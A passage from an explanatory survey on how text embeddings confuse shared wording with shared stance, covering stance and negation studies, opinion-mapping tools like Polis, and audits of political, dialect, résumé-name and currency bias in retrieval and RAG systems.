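| An opponent's, in the same words | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.78 |
| An ally's, in different words | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The opponent's cosine is (4 + 4 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.78, and the ally's is (4 + 0 + 1)/(3√5) ≈ 0.75. The opponent is closer because it shares a vocabulary with the text both are compared to. Without the wording coordinate, the ally's cosine would be 1 and the opponent's 0.6.

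Blair and colleagues split the comparison into two parts:

cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

Here a is the person's own text, p is the statement they prefer, and n is the one they like less. Δ_S is the part of the total that comes from the directions that carry stance and values, and Δ_T is the part that comes from everything else, which the team calls nuisance. In the example, Δ_S is 0.26 and Δ_T is −0.29, so the total is slightly below zero and the ranking is wrong. What counts as nuisance depends on the purpose. Topic is nuisance here, but it is most of what matters for a search engine.

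### Natural and hard comparisons

To test real embeddings, Blair and colleagues used 11 datasets in which 1,462 people had written their own opinions and then rated or voted on other statements. The topics included abortion, campus protests, Brexit and a minimum wage. For each test, they took something a person had written and two statements that the person had rated differently, and checked whether the preferred statement had the higher cosine similarity to the person's text, where guessing would be right half the time.

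The four main encoders were right in 57.8% to 65.2% of these natural comparisons, so cosine similarity predicts agreement to some extent. When the team sorted statements into five bands by their closeness to a person's own text, people approved of the closest band about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the most distant one. But people who share an opinion often share words too, so these results can't separate the effect of shared opinion from that of shared wording.

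The team then had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' statements, one that expressed the same opinion in different words and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. One original began "It should be legal. Religion has no place in politics". The reversed version changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", and its cosine with the original was 0.87. The version that kept the opinion, which said that laws must stay secular to protect freedom, scored only 0.82. The team made 875 of these hard comparisons.

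| Encoder | Natural comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

BGE-large scored 6.3%, much worse than guessing, because it nearly always placed the opponent closer. The test does not fully support Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the success on natural comparisons comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. A hard comparison shows which part is stronger when the two conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree. In the toy example, stance contributes 0.26 even though the nuisance part outweighs it.

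The hard comparisons are also artificial, and GPT-4o's rewrites are not always exact. The secular-laws statement, for example, drops the claim that something should be legal, which makes it a vaguer version of the opinion. In the natural data, four of the 11 datasets have only 11 to 19 participants each but count as much in the average as the large ones.

### Newer encoders and negation

All four encoders date from before 2024, and Blair and colleagues tested newer ones only on the natural comparisons. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9% and Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, scored 60.5%, so neither beat sentence-T5-XL. Instructing an embedding model based on Qwen2 to find statements with the same stance and values didn't help. It scored 53.8%, the same as with its standard instruction for web search.

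In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three models, including the more recent Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They gave each model a claim and an instruction to find arguments that either support or attack it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was the strongest of the three, but 39.7% of the arguments it returned were from the wrong side. A search that ignored the instruction would get about 50% wrong if the claim had equally many arguments on both sides.

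Negation causes similar errors in plain factual sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original, and one of them gave cosine similarities of 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase. Over a larger set of sentences with near-perfect paraphrases, eight models placed the negation closer about 23% of the time. When human raters had judged the paraphrase only roughly equivalent, this rose to about half.

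Cao attributes part of this to the human similarity scale, which grades sentences by shared topic and details and has no rule for negation. A model that places "The horse is white" near "The horse is not white" fits that scale fairly well, but it would be a poor choice for checking whether a chatbot's answer matches the correct one. Some developers do use embeddings for this.

### Training for stance

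The hard comparisons can also serve as training data. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues, had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, and had GPT-4o rewrite a sample of the opinions in the same two ways. For each original, training reduces the loss

log(1 + exp(−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n))))

In the toy example, the loss falls from 0.71 to 0.51 if the model learns to ignore wording. The team proved that giving wording less weight always lowers this loss on data where, on average, a text's wording is closer to that of an opposing text than to that of one that agrees with it. They stopped training early because further training could have taught the model to treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement.

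Training on just 750 of these examples raised sentence-T5-XL from 48.3% to 80.0% on the hard comparisons and e5 from 26.7% to 78.7%, but BGE-large reached only 32.8% and all-mpnet-base 27.4%. Scores on the natural comparisons improved much less, by 0.8 to 3.4 points. About half of sentence-T5-XL's gain on the natural comparisons also appeared when the team trained it on easier examples, in which allies shared words and opponents didn't. The retrained model ranked statements better for 52% of the participants and worse for 31%.

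A better model would not fix many of the remaining errors. GPT-4o classified a sample of 913 of them and attributed 61% to surface similarity, but in 21% the participant had written too little to reveal a view on the statements in question.

Sparacino and colleagues found that training models to distinguish stances can make them more likely to return arguments about the wrong claim. In their training examples, the labelled wrong answer always addressed the right claim but took the wrong side. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of results from the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%. On another test set, however, the share of arguments that had the requested stance but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. For an older model, Instructor-XL, it rose from 7.5% to 22.6%. Blair and colleagues' tests could not have detected this side effect, because all the statements within each of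 their datasets answer the same question or concern the same issue.

The researchers call this "topical collapse". To examine it, they deleted the words of a query one at a time and measured how much the cosine similarity changed. Before training, words in the claim accounted for 75% of the change for Qwen, and words in the instruction accounted for the rest. After training, the claim's share fell to 64%. Training had shifted some of the model's sensitivity from the claim to instruction words like "supporting".

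They then varied the wrong answers, so that a third were on the wrong side, a third were about another claim, and a third were both. This reduced Qwen's off-topic share from 11.7% to 9.8% on the main evaluation set. It fell to 7.8% when Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote some of the arguments to accept the same facts but deny that they supported the claim. For the other two models, Instructor-XL and BGE-Large, the off-topic share fell but the wrong-side share went back up. Instructor-XL's off-topic share halved to 5.1%, while its wrong-side share rose from 17.5% to 31.4%. Qwen is by far the largest of the three, so capacity may explain the difference, but three models are too few to be sure.

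Qwen's own off-the-shelf reranker, a slower second-stage model that processes the query and the argument together, only reduced the wrong-side share from 39.7% to 38.5%. When it re-sorted the results of the retrained model, it undid most of the training, and the share of correct results fell from 95% to 64.5%. Processing both texts together doesn't help if the second model has also learned to give higher scores to texts that share a topic.

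### Whether the embedding already contains stance

One reply to all this is that the embeddings do contain stance and the default distance merely hides it. Blair and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Where participants had already voted on some statements, the team left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and learned a map L from those votes. It then scored each statement by

U(a, x) = −‖Lᵀa − Lᵀx‖²

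where a is the embedding of the person's own text and x that of the statement. The map keeps 20 directions and discards the rest. In the toy example, a map that kept only the stance coordinate would put the ally at distance 0 and the opponent at distance 2.

With a separate map for each dataset, accuracy reached 77.6% on the natural comparisons and 81.1% on the hard ones, although the maps were trained without hard examples. In the case about religion and politics, similarity to the reversed statement fell from 0.87 to −0.74, while similarity to the ally's statement rose to 0.99. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to match the retrained model. A more flexible, nonlinear map did worse, at 73.5% and 66.5%. The information was already in the embeddings, as it was for the map that separated synonyms from antonyms.

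Cao's results on negation suggest the same. Cao calculated how much each embedding coordinate helps a paraphrase score higher for similarity than a negated sentence, and gave the helpful coordinates more weight. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, where guessing would be right a third of the time, average accuracy rose from 59% to 75%. Three larger models built on language models improved from 65% to 77%.

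The reply is correct that much of the information is there, but it understates the difficulty of using it, because somebody has to supply labels of the right kind. The weights that Cao learned from simple negations raised the score on the harder test by only 2.4 points, and most of the gain came from training on the harder sentences. Blair and colleagues' maps need votes on each topic, and their general retraining, which needs none, reached only 68.6%. Most search engines and clustering programs have no such labels and use the default distance.

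A map learned from votes can also measure things other than opinion. When the team learned the maps on the retrained model instead of the original, accuracy on the natural comparisons hardly changed (78.0%), but accuracy on the hard ones rose from 81.1% to 87.4%. Blair and colleagues suggest that the original maps had kept some directions that reflect wording and happened to correlate with opinion among the participants. If most opponents of a plan write in one dialect, a map learned from their votes may partly measure dialect, and would then misplace a supporter who writes the same way.

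### What a text implies

People often convey a position without stating it. "Bart managed to pass the test" suggests that his success was a surprise, and "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. Sun and colleagues argue that embeddings should capture such meaning. Their pilot study compared 14 embedding models with a baseline that only counts words and word pieces, testing three levels of meaning: what a sentence implies, what position its speaker takes, and what it conveys about social groups or politics.

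| Test | Word counts | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| What a sentence suggests | 56.5% | 80.3% |
| What a sentence takes for granted | 75.3% | 87.7% |
| What words like "she" or "here" refer to | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| The speaker's stance | 73.4% | 83.7% |
| Implicit hate speech | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| Social bias | 80.7% | 85.4% |
| Political lean of news articles | 41.6% | 71.5% |

Averaged over the seven tests, the word-count baseline scored 62.2% and the best single model scored 75.2%. Sun and colleagues describe the models as only marginally better than the baseline. That description fits the smaller encoders, which averaged between 64.8% and 69.8%, better than it fits the models built on large language models, which beat the baseline by about 11 to 13 points. One of the smaller encoders did slightly worse than word counts on stance.

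The baseline identifies social bias 80.7% of the time just by counting words. Much of that dataset must therefore contain telltale words, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a model understands what people leave unsaid. The researchers also adapted all seven datasets, which were built for other purposes.

Sun and colleagues consider two objections to their proposal. Surface meaning may be enough for search and recommendation, and large language models may be better suited to interpreting context, leaving embeddings to do a simpler job quickly. Both objections are reasonable when a language model processes the texts afterwards, but they don't help a researcher who groups comments by embedding distance and reports the groups as opinions.

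Some implied meaning also depends on the listener. Sun and colleagues note that dropping the g in "workin'" can sound friendly in one setting and uneducated in another. A single embedding of the sentence can't represent both reactions.

### Maps of opinion

Polis, a free tool for large public consultations, avoids most of these problems by comparing participants' votes instead of their wording. Participants see short statements, vote agree, disagree or pass on each, and can add their own. Taiwan used it to consult the public on regulating Uber. As *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) explains, the software arranges the votes in a table, reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, and divides the participants into groups that voted alike. Two people who vote in opposite ways appear far apart on the map even if they write in the same words.

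A vote map also depends on assumptions. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. The software can report only two to five groups, however divided the public is. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports five groups, the maximum, among 104 online voters in a Taiwanese consultation on AI. The organisers choose the opening statements and may reject new ones, and participants had access to fewer than half of the statements. Each calculation also starts from the result of the previous one, so Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the votes alone. He advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting ends.

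Missing votes are another difficulty. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, so the position of someone who has cast few votes depends heavily on how others voted. The paper adds that the method for drawing the map was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people end up far from the centre of their own group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes other systems that estimate missing votes from patterns in the observed ones. A new statement, however, has no votes on which to base an estimate.

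Text embeddings are attractive here because they can place a new statement or participant before anyone has voted. Some researchers already use them this way. Blair and colleagues mention an audit of online deliberation that used cosine similarity to measure how well a set of questions served each participant.

A map built on wording could get the groups badly wrong, though. Suppose four residents comment on a plan to close a street market. Two write like planning officers, one for the plan at (2, 2, 1) and one against it at (2, 2, −1). Two write like stallholders, one for it at (2, −2, 1) and one against it at (2, −2, −1). Opponents who share a style are 2 apart, and allies with different styles are 4 apart, so a program that looks for two groups will put residents with the same style together. This would split each side of the dispute by social background, whereas grouping the residents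 by their votes would separate supporters from opponents.

Real data are less extreme. Blair and colleagues used only the embeddings of what people wrote to group participants in three political discussions on Remesh, a platform where people write answers and vote on each other's. On average, participants agreed with comments from their own group 5.6 percentage points more often than with comments from other groups. Retraining the embedding model raised the difference to 6.7 points. Random groups would give a difference close to zero, so the text-based groups do reflect opinion, but only slightly. The team says maps of opinion made this way can help people make sense of a debate but should not be a basis for binding decisions.

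Votes can merge different views too. Someone who finds a proposed ban too weak and someone who finds it too strict may both vote against it, and the difference would show only in their own words. Language models could read those words, but they make other mistakes. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) found in *PERSPECTRA* that the models tend to overestimate how many distinct opinions a passage contains. They also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to match debate opinions with Reddit comments, and human raters gave the best matches an average of only 3.31 out of 5 for relevance to the topic.

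Another approach is to give each disputed question its own score. *PRISM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that ordinary embeddings place news reports of the same event close together whatever their slant. The system finds topics that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets cover, uses a language model to describe each side's position, and scores an article by how much better it fits one description than the other. The training labels come from ratings of whole outlets, so every training article from a left-wing outlet is labelled left-wing.

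In *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025) record a person's stance on each of several concepts in a debate as for (1), against (−1) or neutral (0). Their example is a dispute about banning hunting.

| Concept | Defender of hunting | Critic of hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting for food | 1 | −1 |
| Trophy hunting | −1 | −1 |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 |
| Eating meat | 1 | 0 |

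The rows of the table show that the two people disagree only about hunting for food and that both reject trophy hunting, so Plenz and colleagues suggest a compromise that bans trophy hunting and limits other hunting to a sustainable level. A simple for-or-against label would miss this agreement and make them opponents. The cosine between the two columns is 0.29, which alone also suggests that they have little in common. The method still depends on which concepts someone chooses. If the list had contained only "hunting", the table would not have shown that they agree about trophy hunting.

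## Tests of search, screening and retrieval systems

Search engines and hiring tools turn distances into rankings, so a small difference in distance matters to people only if it changes who or what ranks highest. GDELT Project's *The Severe Gender & Racial Bias In Embedding Search* describes an informal test using six short invented passages about a chief executive, each written with male and with female pronouns. The project ranked all twelve versions by closeness to the query "ceo". The male version scored higher in every pair, by 0.010 to 0.023. But the passages also differed in other ways, and pronouns decided the order only when two passages were otherwise nearly tied. The highest female version outranked three of the male ones.

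Near ties are common when a system ranks thousands of similar documents or applicants. In all the larger studies of such rankings, researchers reconstruct them by running widely used embedding models on their own collections of text. Evidence about live systems is limited to a few audits of hiring software and a lawsuit.

### Political queries

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) studied whether a query that hints at the user's politics gets different results. They ran all their tests offline, on five embedding models and BM25, a keyword method that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

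The documents were about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a service that groups news reports on the same story and labels them as left, centre or right. The team kept equal numbers of left and right articles. GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair about the economics of a $10.10 minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how it would benefit low-income workers, and the right-leaning one is about how it would harm jobs and small businesses.

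The team scored each list of results by

lean = (R − L) / k

where R and L are the numbers of right-leaning and left-leaning articles among the first k. Ten results with six right-leaning articles and four left-leaning ones have a lean of 0.2. The gap in the table is the lean for right-leaning queries minus the lean for left-leaning ones, so a positive gap means that results shift towards the asker's side.

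| Retriever | Written pairs | Written pairs, adjusted for vocabulary | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

All the gaps in the first column are statistically significant but small. A gap of 0.045 over ten results amounts to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one about once in every four or five searches, and a gap of 0.023 to doing so about once in every nine.

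Keyword search had almost the largest gap, so embeddings can't be the only cause. A query about job losses shares words with articles about job losses, and right-leaning outlets probably publish more of those articles.

Tang and colleagues argue that the embedding models also respond to something beyond vocabulary. They scored each query by how strongly its words distinguish left-leaning from right-leaning queries, and estimated what the gap would be if two queries had the same score. Most of the gap remained, but so did most of BM25's, and BM25 only matches words. The adjustment must therefore miss much of the effect of vocabulary, and may do so for the embedding models too.

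They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a property from an embedding. The probes identified a query's political leaning with a score of about 85%. In every model except BGE-large, most layers held more information about that leaning than separate word vectors did. The team acknowledges that these results show the information is available but don't show that the ranking depends on it.

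The Reddit questions provide a more natural test. They come from two forums, one for questions to liberals and one for questions to conservatives. Two language models sorted the posts by the writer's apparent politics, which left 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative questions. Many of the retrieved articles had nothing to do with the question, so two language models also judged relevance, and only 7% of the results were judged relevant by both. The last column uses only those articles, so it is on a different scale from the other columns.

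Without that filter, BM25 found so much irrelevant text that its gap on Reddit vanished, while the embedding models kept gaps of 0.020 to 0.056. This is better evidence that the embedding models match more than shared words. However, liberals and conservatives also ask about different subjects. After the vocabulary adjustment, the unfiltered gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 were too small to distinguish from zero, while the other three embedding models kept gaps of 0.022 to 0.036.

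### Health questions in two dialects

The same team tested retrieval with health questions in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and in what it calls White Mainstream English. The collection held 112,165 answers doctors had given patients on a medical website. For each question, the retriever had to find the answer the patient originally received.

The score for a question is 1/r, where r is the rank of that answer. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. If one answer in ten drops from first place to second, the average score falls by 0.05.

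For a controlled comparison, Tang and colleagues used existing software to make three versions of each of 4,999 White Mainstream English questions, adding features of African American Language. They also compared 647 real questions in African American Language with 659 real ones in White Mainstream English. In the next table, a positive gap means questions in African American Language scored worse. The last column shows how much the average score changed when GPT-5 mini translated the 647 real questions into White Mainstream English.

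| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 | +0.032 |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | +0.044 |
| Octen Embedding 8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.024 | 0.040 | +0.023 |

Every retriever, again including the keyword method, did worse on African American Language in both comparisons, although BGE-large's gap on the real questions could be due to chance.

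Each comparison has a weakness. The rewriting software sometimes garbled the text, turning "I'm" into "Shems" or switching from "I" to "she" mid-question, which would make any retriever do worse. Probes told the two dialects apart with a score of about 99%, but the garbling probably made that easier. The real questions came from different patients with different complaints. Words such as "periods" and "baby" helped distinguish the two groups, so some of the gap may reflect which subjects are hard to search for. A classifier also chose the questions by their wording alone, so some of the writers may just have been typing in a hurry.

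The translations help separate these causes because the patients and their complaints stay the same. BGE-large, Llama-Nemotron and BM25 improved, which suggests that dialect was part of their problem. Translation changed almost nothing for Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI's model. From this result, Tang and colleagues estimate that natural dialect features reduce these three models' performance by no more than about 0.015, far less than their gaps on the real questions. Translation errors may have hidden some of the benefit, since language models make mistakes with African American Language. Still, the results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that dialect alone causes the disparity, at least for these three models.

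*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that an embedding model based on Google's Gemma 3 gives matched texts in different dialects a high similarity. Retrieval can still fail despite this similarity. When a system searches 112,165 candidates for the answer to a question, even a slight shift in the question's embedding can cause it to rank other answers above the right one.

### When matching the asker is a service

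A search engine is supposed to respond to what people write, so a difference in results isn't harmful in itself. Tang and colleagues give the example of sickle cell disease. It is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can legitimately call for different medical documents.

The signal is relevant only if it changes what would answer the question. In the health test, a rewritten question had the same correct answer as the original, so patients who lost places in the ranking did not benefit from the change.

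The political test is harder to judge. Someone who asks what a minimum wage would cost small businesses is requesting different information from someone who asks how it would help workers, and giving both the same articles would serve at least one of them badly. So part of the gap is an ordinary result of relevance. But the classifiers labelled as conservative a Reddit question about why the government needs the Alien Enemies Act to deport people who were always subject to deportation. That question has a legal answer that doesn't depend on the asker's party, and tilting the sources towards one side would make the answer harder to find.

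Tang and colleagues worry that such tilts reinforce what people already believe and so contribute to polarization. Their experiment measures only the articles, so it can't show whether a shift of one article in several searches affects readers this way. The risk is probably greater when a chatbot reads the articles and gives a single answer, because the user may never learn what the other sources said.

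Hiring differs from both cases because the employer runs the search, while the identity signal comes from an applicant who had no say in it. A name doesn't affect whether someone can do the job, so any ranking that depends on it is hard to defend as a service.

### Résumés with different names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated hiring as a search in which the job description is the query and the résumés are the documents. They used 554 real résumés and 571 real job descriptions in nine occupations, and three open embedding models that ranked among the best for search in April 2024: E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

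The researchers put a name at the top of each anonymous résumé. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans. The first name came from one of four lists of 20 names, one list each for names associated with Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Each résumé therefore appeared under 80 names, so any difference in its score came from the name.

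For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity and tested statistically whether the groups appeared equally often. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
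| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

Black men did worst, and an average over race or gender alone would have hidden how badly. The favoured groups didn't match the groups that dominate each occupation. For example, one model favoured female names for engineering jobs. Wilson and Caliskan take this as a sign that the models treat White and male names as a general default rather than applying stereotypes about particular jobs.

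These percentages count tests with a statistically significant difference, not applicants, and with so many comparisons even a small difference can be significant. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) write in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a later summary for the Brookings Institution, that Black men's résumés were "selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those of Black women, but the figure is the share of tests that favoured Black men. The differences in selection were often more modest. In one typical case, GritLM gave White names an advantage of about 10% among accountants.

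Even a modest effect can matter, because in these models the average cosine similarity was only 0.044 higher for résumés from the right occupation than for résumés from the wrong one.

The choice of names mattered even more than the table suggests. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan chose names that were equally common, the result reversed, and Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. So the models may have been penalising rare names rather than Black names as such, which would fit the effect of word frequency on cosine that Zhou and colleagues found. Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage, since Black Americans are a minority and their distinctive names are rarer in print, but a developer would need to correct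 for rarity as well as race.

The share of tests with a gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2% when the résumés were shortened to just a name and a job title, presumably because the name then made up more of the text.

### How often a ranking counts as discriminatory

In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) returned to their earlier data to measure how large the disparities were. For each ranking, they divided the lower of two groups' selection rates by the higher. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

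When GritLM compared White men with Black men, the average ratio among the top 50 candidates was 0.763, but the ratio in individual rankings ranged from 0.042 to 1. It fell below 0.8 in 55.4% of rankings. Under a stricter threshold of 0.666, which the researchers based on statistical significance, only 20.7% counted as discriminatory. They therefore estimated the chance of harm at between about 20% and 57%.

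Luck alone accounts for some of these cases. If an employer drew 50 people at random from a pool of 80 split evenly between the two groups, the ratio would fall below 0.8 about a quarter of the time and to 0.666 or lower about 4% of the time. The ratio also doesn't show which group did worse. It is still more useful than a count of significant tests because it gives the size of the disadvantage. In the studies of fairness in hiring that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results came without any estimate of how much they might vary.

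### Newer models

Later studies of résumé screening have mostly tested chatbots, which give written judgements of candidates instead of measuring the distance between embeddings. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to invite fictional applicants to a phone interview. The test used 24,024 pairs of applicants per model, with identical histories but different names within each pair. GPT-3.5, from 2023, selected applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large experiment with human employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The pattern for gender was similar, with most newer models favouring women.

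*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports less uniform results. One version of Gemini marked down Black men applying for human resources jobs and Hispanic men applying for fraud investigation jobs, but there was no clear difference for several other groups.

Neither result carries over to embedding models. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training chatbots receive after they have learned to predict text, which discourages them from discriminating. Embedding models usually get contrastive training instead, which does nothing to discourage a preference for familiar names. If a company uses an embedding model to choose which applicants a chatbot assesses, the chatbot's fairness won't help applicants the embedding model has already screened out.

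More recent work on embedding models for hiring has examined distances between texts rather than selections. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions and treated a low average cosine similarity between them as gender bias. The average was 0.776 for the ordinary E5 model, 0.599 for a version trained to imitate another model's output, and 0.764 for a version trained to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs.

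The drop to 0.599 may not show that the model treats women differently, because the measure never compares men with men. Training that spreads all biographies further apart would also lower the cosine. When Yadav removed features that all the embeddings share, the result was unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, with stereotyped sentences, gave the first finding some support. Yadav also shows how easily such audits go wrong. A first analysis treated hundreds of millions of comparisons among a few thousand biographies as independent, and so reported a trivial difference of 0.0046 as overwhelming evidence.

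Removing names from résumés leaves many other clues to gender. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women more often wrote "cared" or "volunteered" and men more often wrote "repaired" or "competed", and these differences were associated with differences in who was hired. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compares nine embedding models on biographies with and without explicit signs of gender, and measures how well a classifier can still detect the person's gender. Its remedy is adversarial debiasing, which trains a system to predict a candidate's suitability while making gender harder to recover. But some clues are also qualifications, so a system that ignores everything connected with gender may have to ignore a degree from a women's college or years of work as a midwife.

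### What is known about live hiring systems

Vendors rarely let outsiders test their software, so there are few observations of hiring tools in use. Wilson and Caliskan describe an audit by Britain's data protection regulator that found several problems with fairness and privacy and led to nearly 300 recommendations. They also mention a 2021 audit in which a vendor cooperated with researchers. It found no harmful disparity, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that had marked down graduates of women's colleges. None of these cases isolates the effect of embeddings.

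The most prominent current dispute concerns Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants for employers. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) traces the case to a 2023 complaint by Derek Mobley, who claims that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the company must face claims in California, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the claims are true, and the ruling does not measure how the software ranks people.

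New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. But Wilson and Caliskan point out that employers don't have to disclose the results if a person also takes part in the decision, and that employers judge for themselves whether they qualify for this exemption.

### Currency names and credit

Signals of wealth can matter in finance, as names do in hiring. Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 embedding models in *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*. The models often failed to treat a currency's name, symbol and abbreviation, such as "rupee", "₹" and "INR", as equivalent. They also placed some currencies disproportionately close to descriptions of risk or poverty.

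The team then ran benchmark tests in which they replaced one currency with another in the text given to systems that use embeddings. This sometimes changed the apparent sentiment of a sentence or the prediction of whether a borrower would default.

A change of currency can justify a different prediction. A debt of 50,000 yen is far smaller than a debt of 50,000 dollars, so a fair test has to convert the amount when it changes the currency. Inflation and interest rates also differ between currencies, but these are facts about an economy that a lender can enter directly. A borrower shouldn't look riskier because newspapers tend to mention their currency in stories about poverty.

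### Offsetting bias in a chatbot

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. Bias can come from the document collection, the embedding model that searches it, or the language model that writes the answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied how these biases combine, using questions that have many correct answers. If somebody asks for a famous singer, an embedding model that favours men might retrieve a page about Michael Jackson, but a collection with more pages about women makes it more likely to retrieve one about Whitney Houston.

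They scored bias from −1, when every document or answer concerns men, to 1, when every one concerns women. For political questions, −1 meant always liberal and 1 always conservative. They describe the whole system as

R = sE + L + ε

R is the bias of the final answers, E is the bias of the documents that the embedding model ranks first, and L is the bias of the language model when it answers without documents. The sensitivity s is how strongly a change in the retrieved documents affects the answers, and ε is everything else. The document collection has no separate term because it already affects E.

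If L is −0.4, s is 0.8 and ε is zero, the answers have a bias of −0.4 when the embedding model has none. An embedding model with a bias of 0.5 in the opposite direction would bring the answers' bias to zero. Kim and colleagues propose this remedy. They trained 120 versions of GTE-base, a small embedding model, to favour women or conservative views by different amounts, and connected 40 of them to six language models.

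On gender, the original embedding model had a bias of −0.25 and the language models had biases between −0.51 and −0.67. Versions of the embedding model with a bias of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in favour of women balanced the answers. This worked even for Llama 405B, which is several thousand times larger than GTE-base. On politics, the embedding bias needed varied much more, as these four models show.

| Language model | Political bias alone | With the original embedding model | Embedding bias needed for balance |
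|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

A developer can't use the formula to predict the right correction from the separate biases of the embedding model and the language model, and has to measure each combination. For Llama 405B, changing the embedding model's political bias from −0.43 to 0.04 moved the answers from −0.47 to zero, so s is about 1, and a neutral embedding model would leave the answers at about −0.04. On its own, however, Llama 405B scores −0.81, so the leftover term ε must be about 0.77, nearly as large as the bias it is supposed to correct. Apparently the documents largely replaced the language model's own preferences.

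The correction did little harm to ordinary search performance. On a standard benchmark, the original embedding model scored 0.526, the gender-balanced versions scored 0.519 to 0.528, and the politically balanced ones scored 0.481 to 0.526. The correction still worked when the researchers slightly changed the mix of documents. But when they trained an embedding model too heavily, the answers no longer followed the documents predictably.

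These too were offline experiments, with one retrieved document per question. A corrected embedding model would be a poor choice for a search page, where people would see a list of documents skewed towards women or conservatives. It would also need a new correction whenever the company replaced its language model. The target is also a value judgement. For the political questions, balance means choosing the liberal and the conservative answer equally often, which isn't neutral if the evidence on a question favours one of them.

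## Criticism from media theory, the humanities and the study of language

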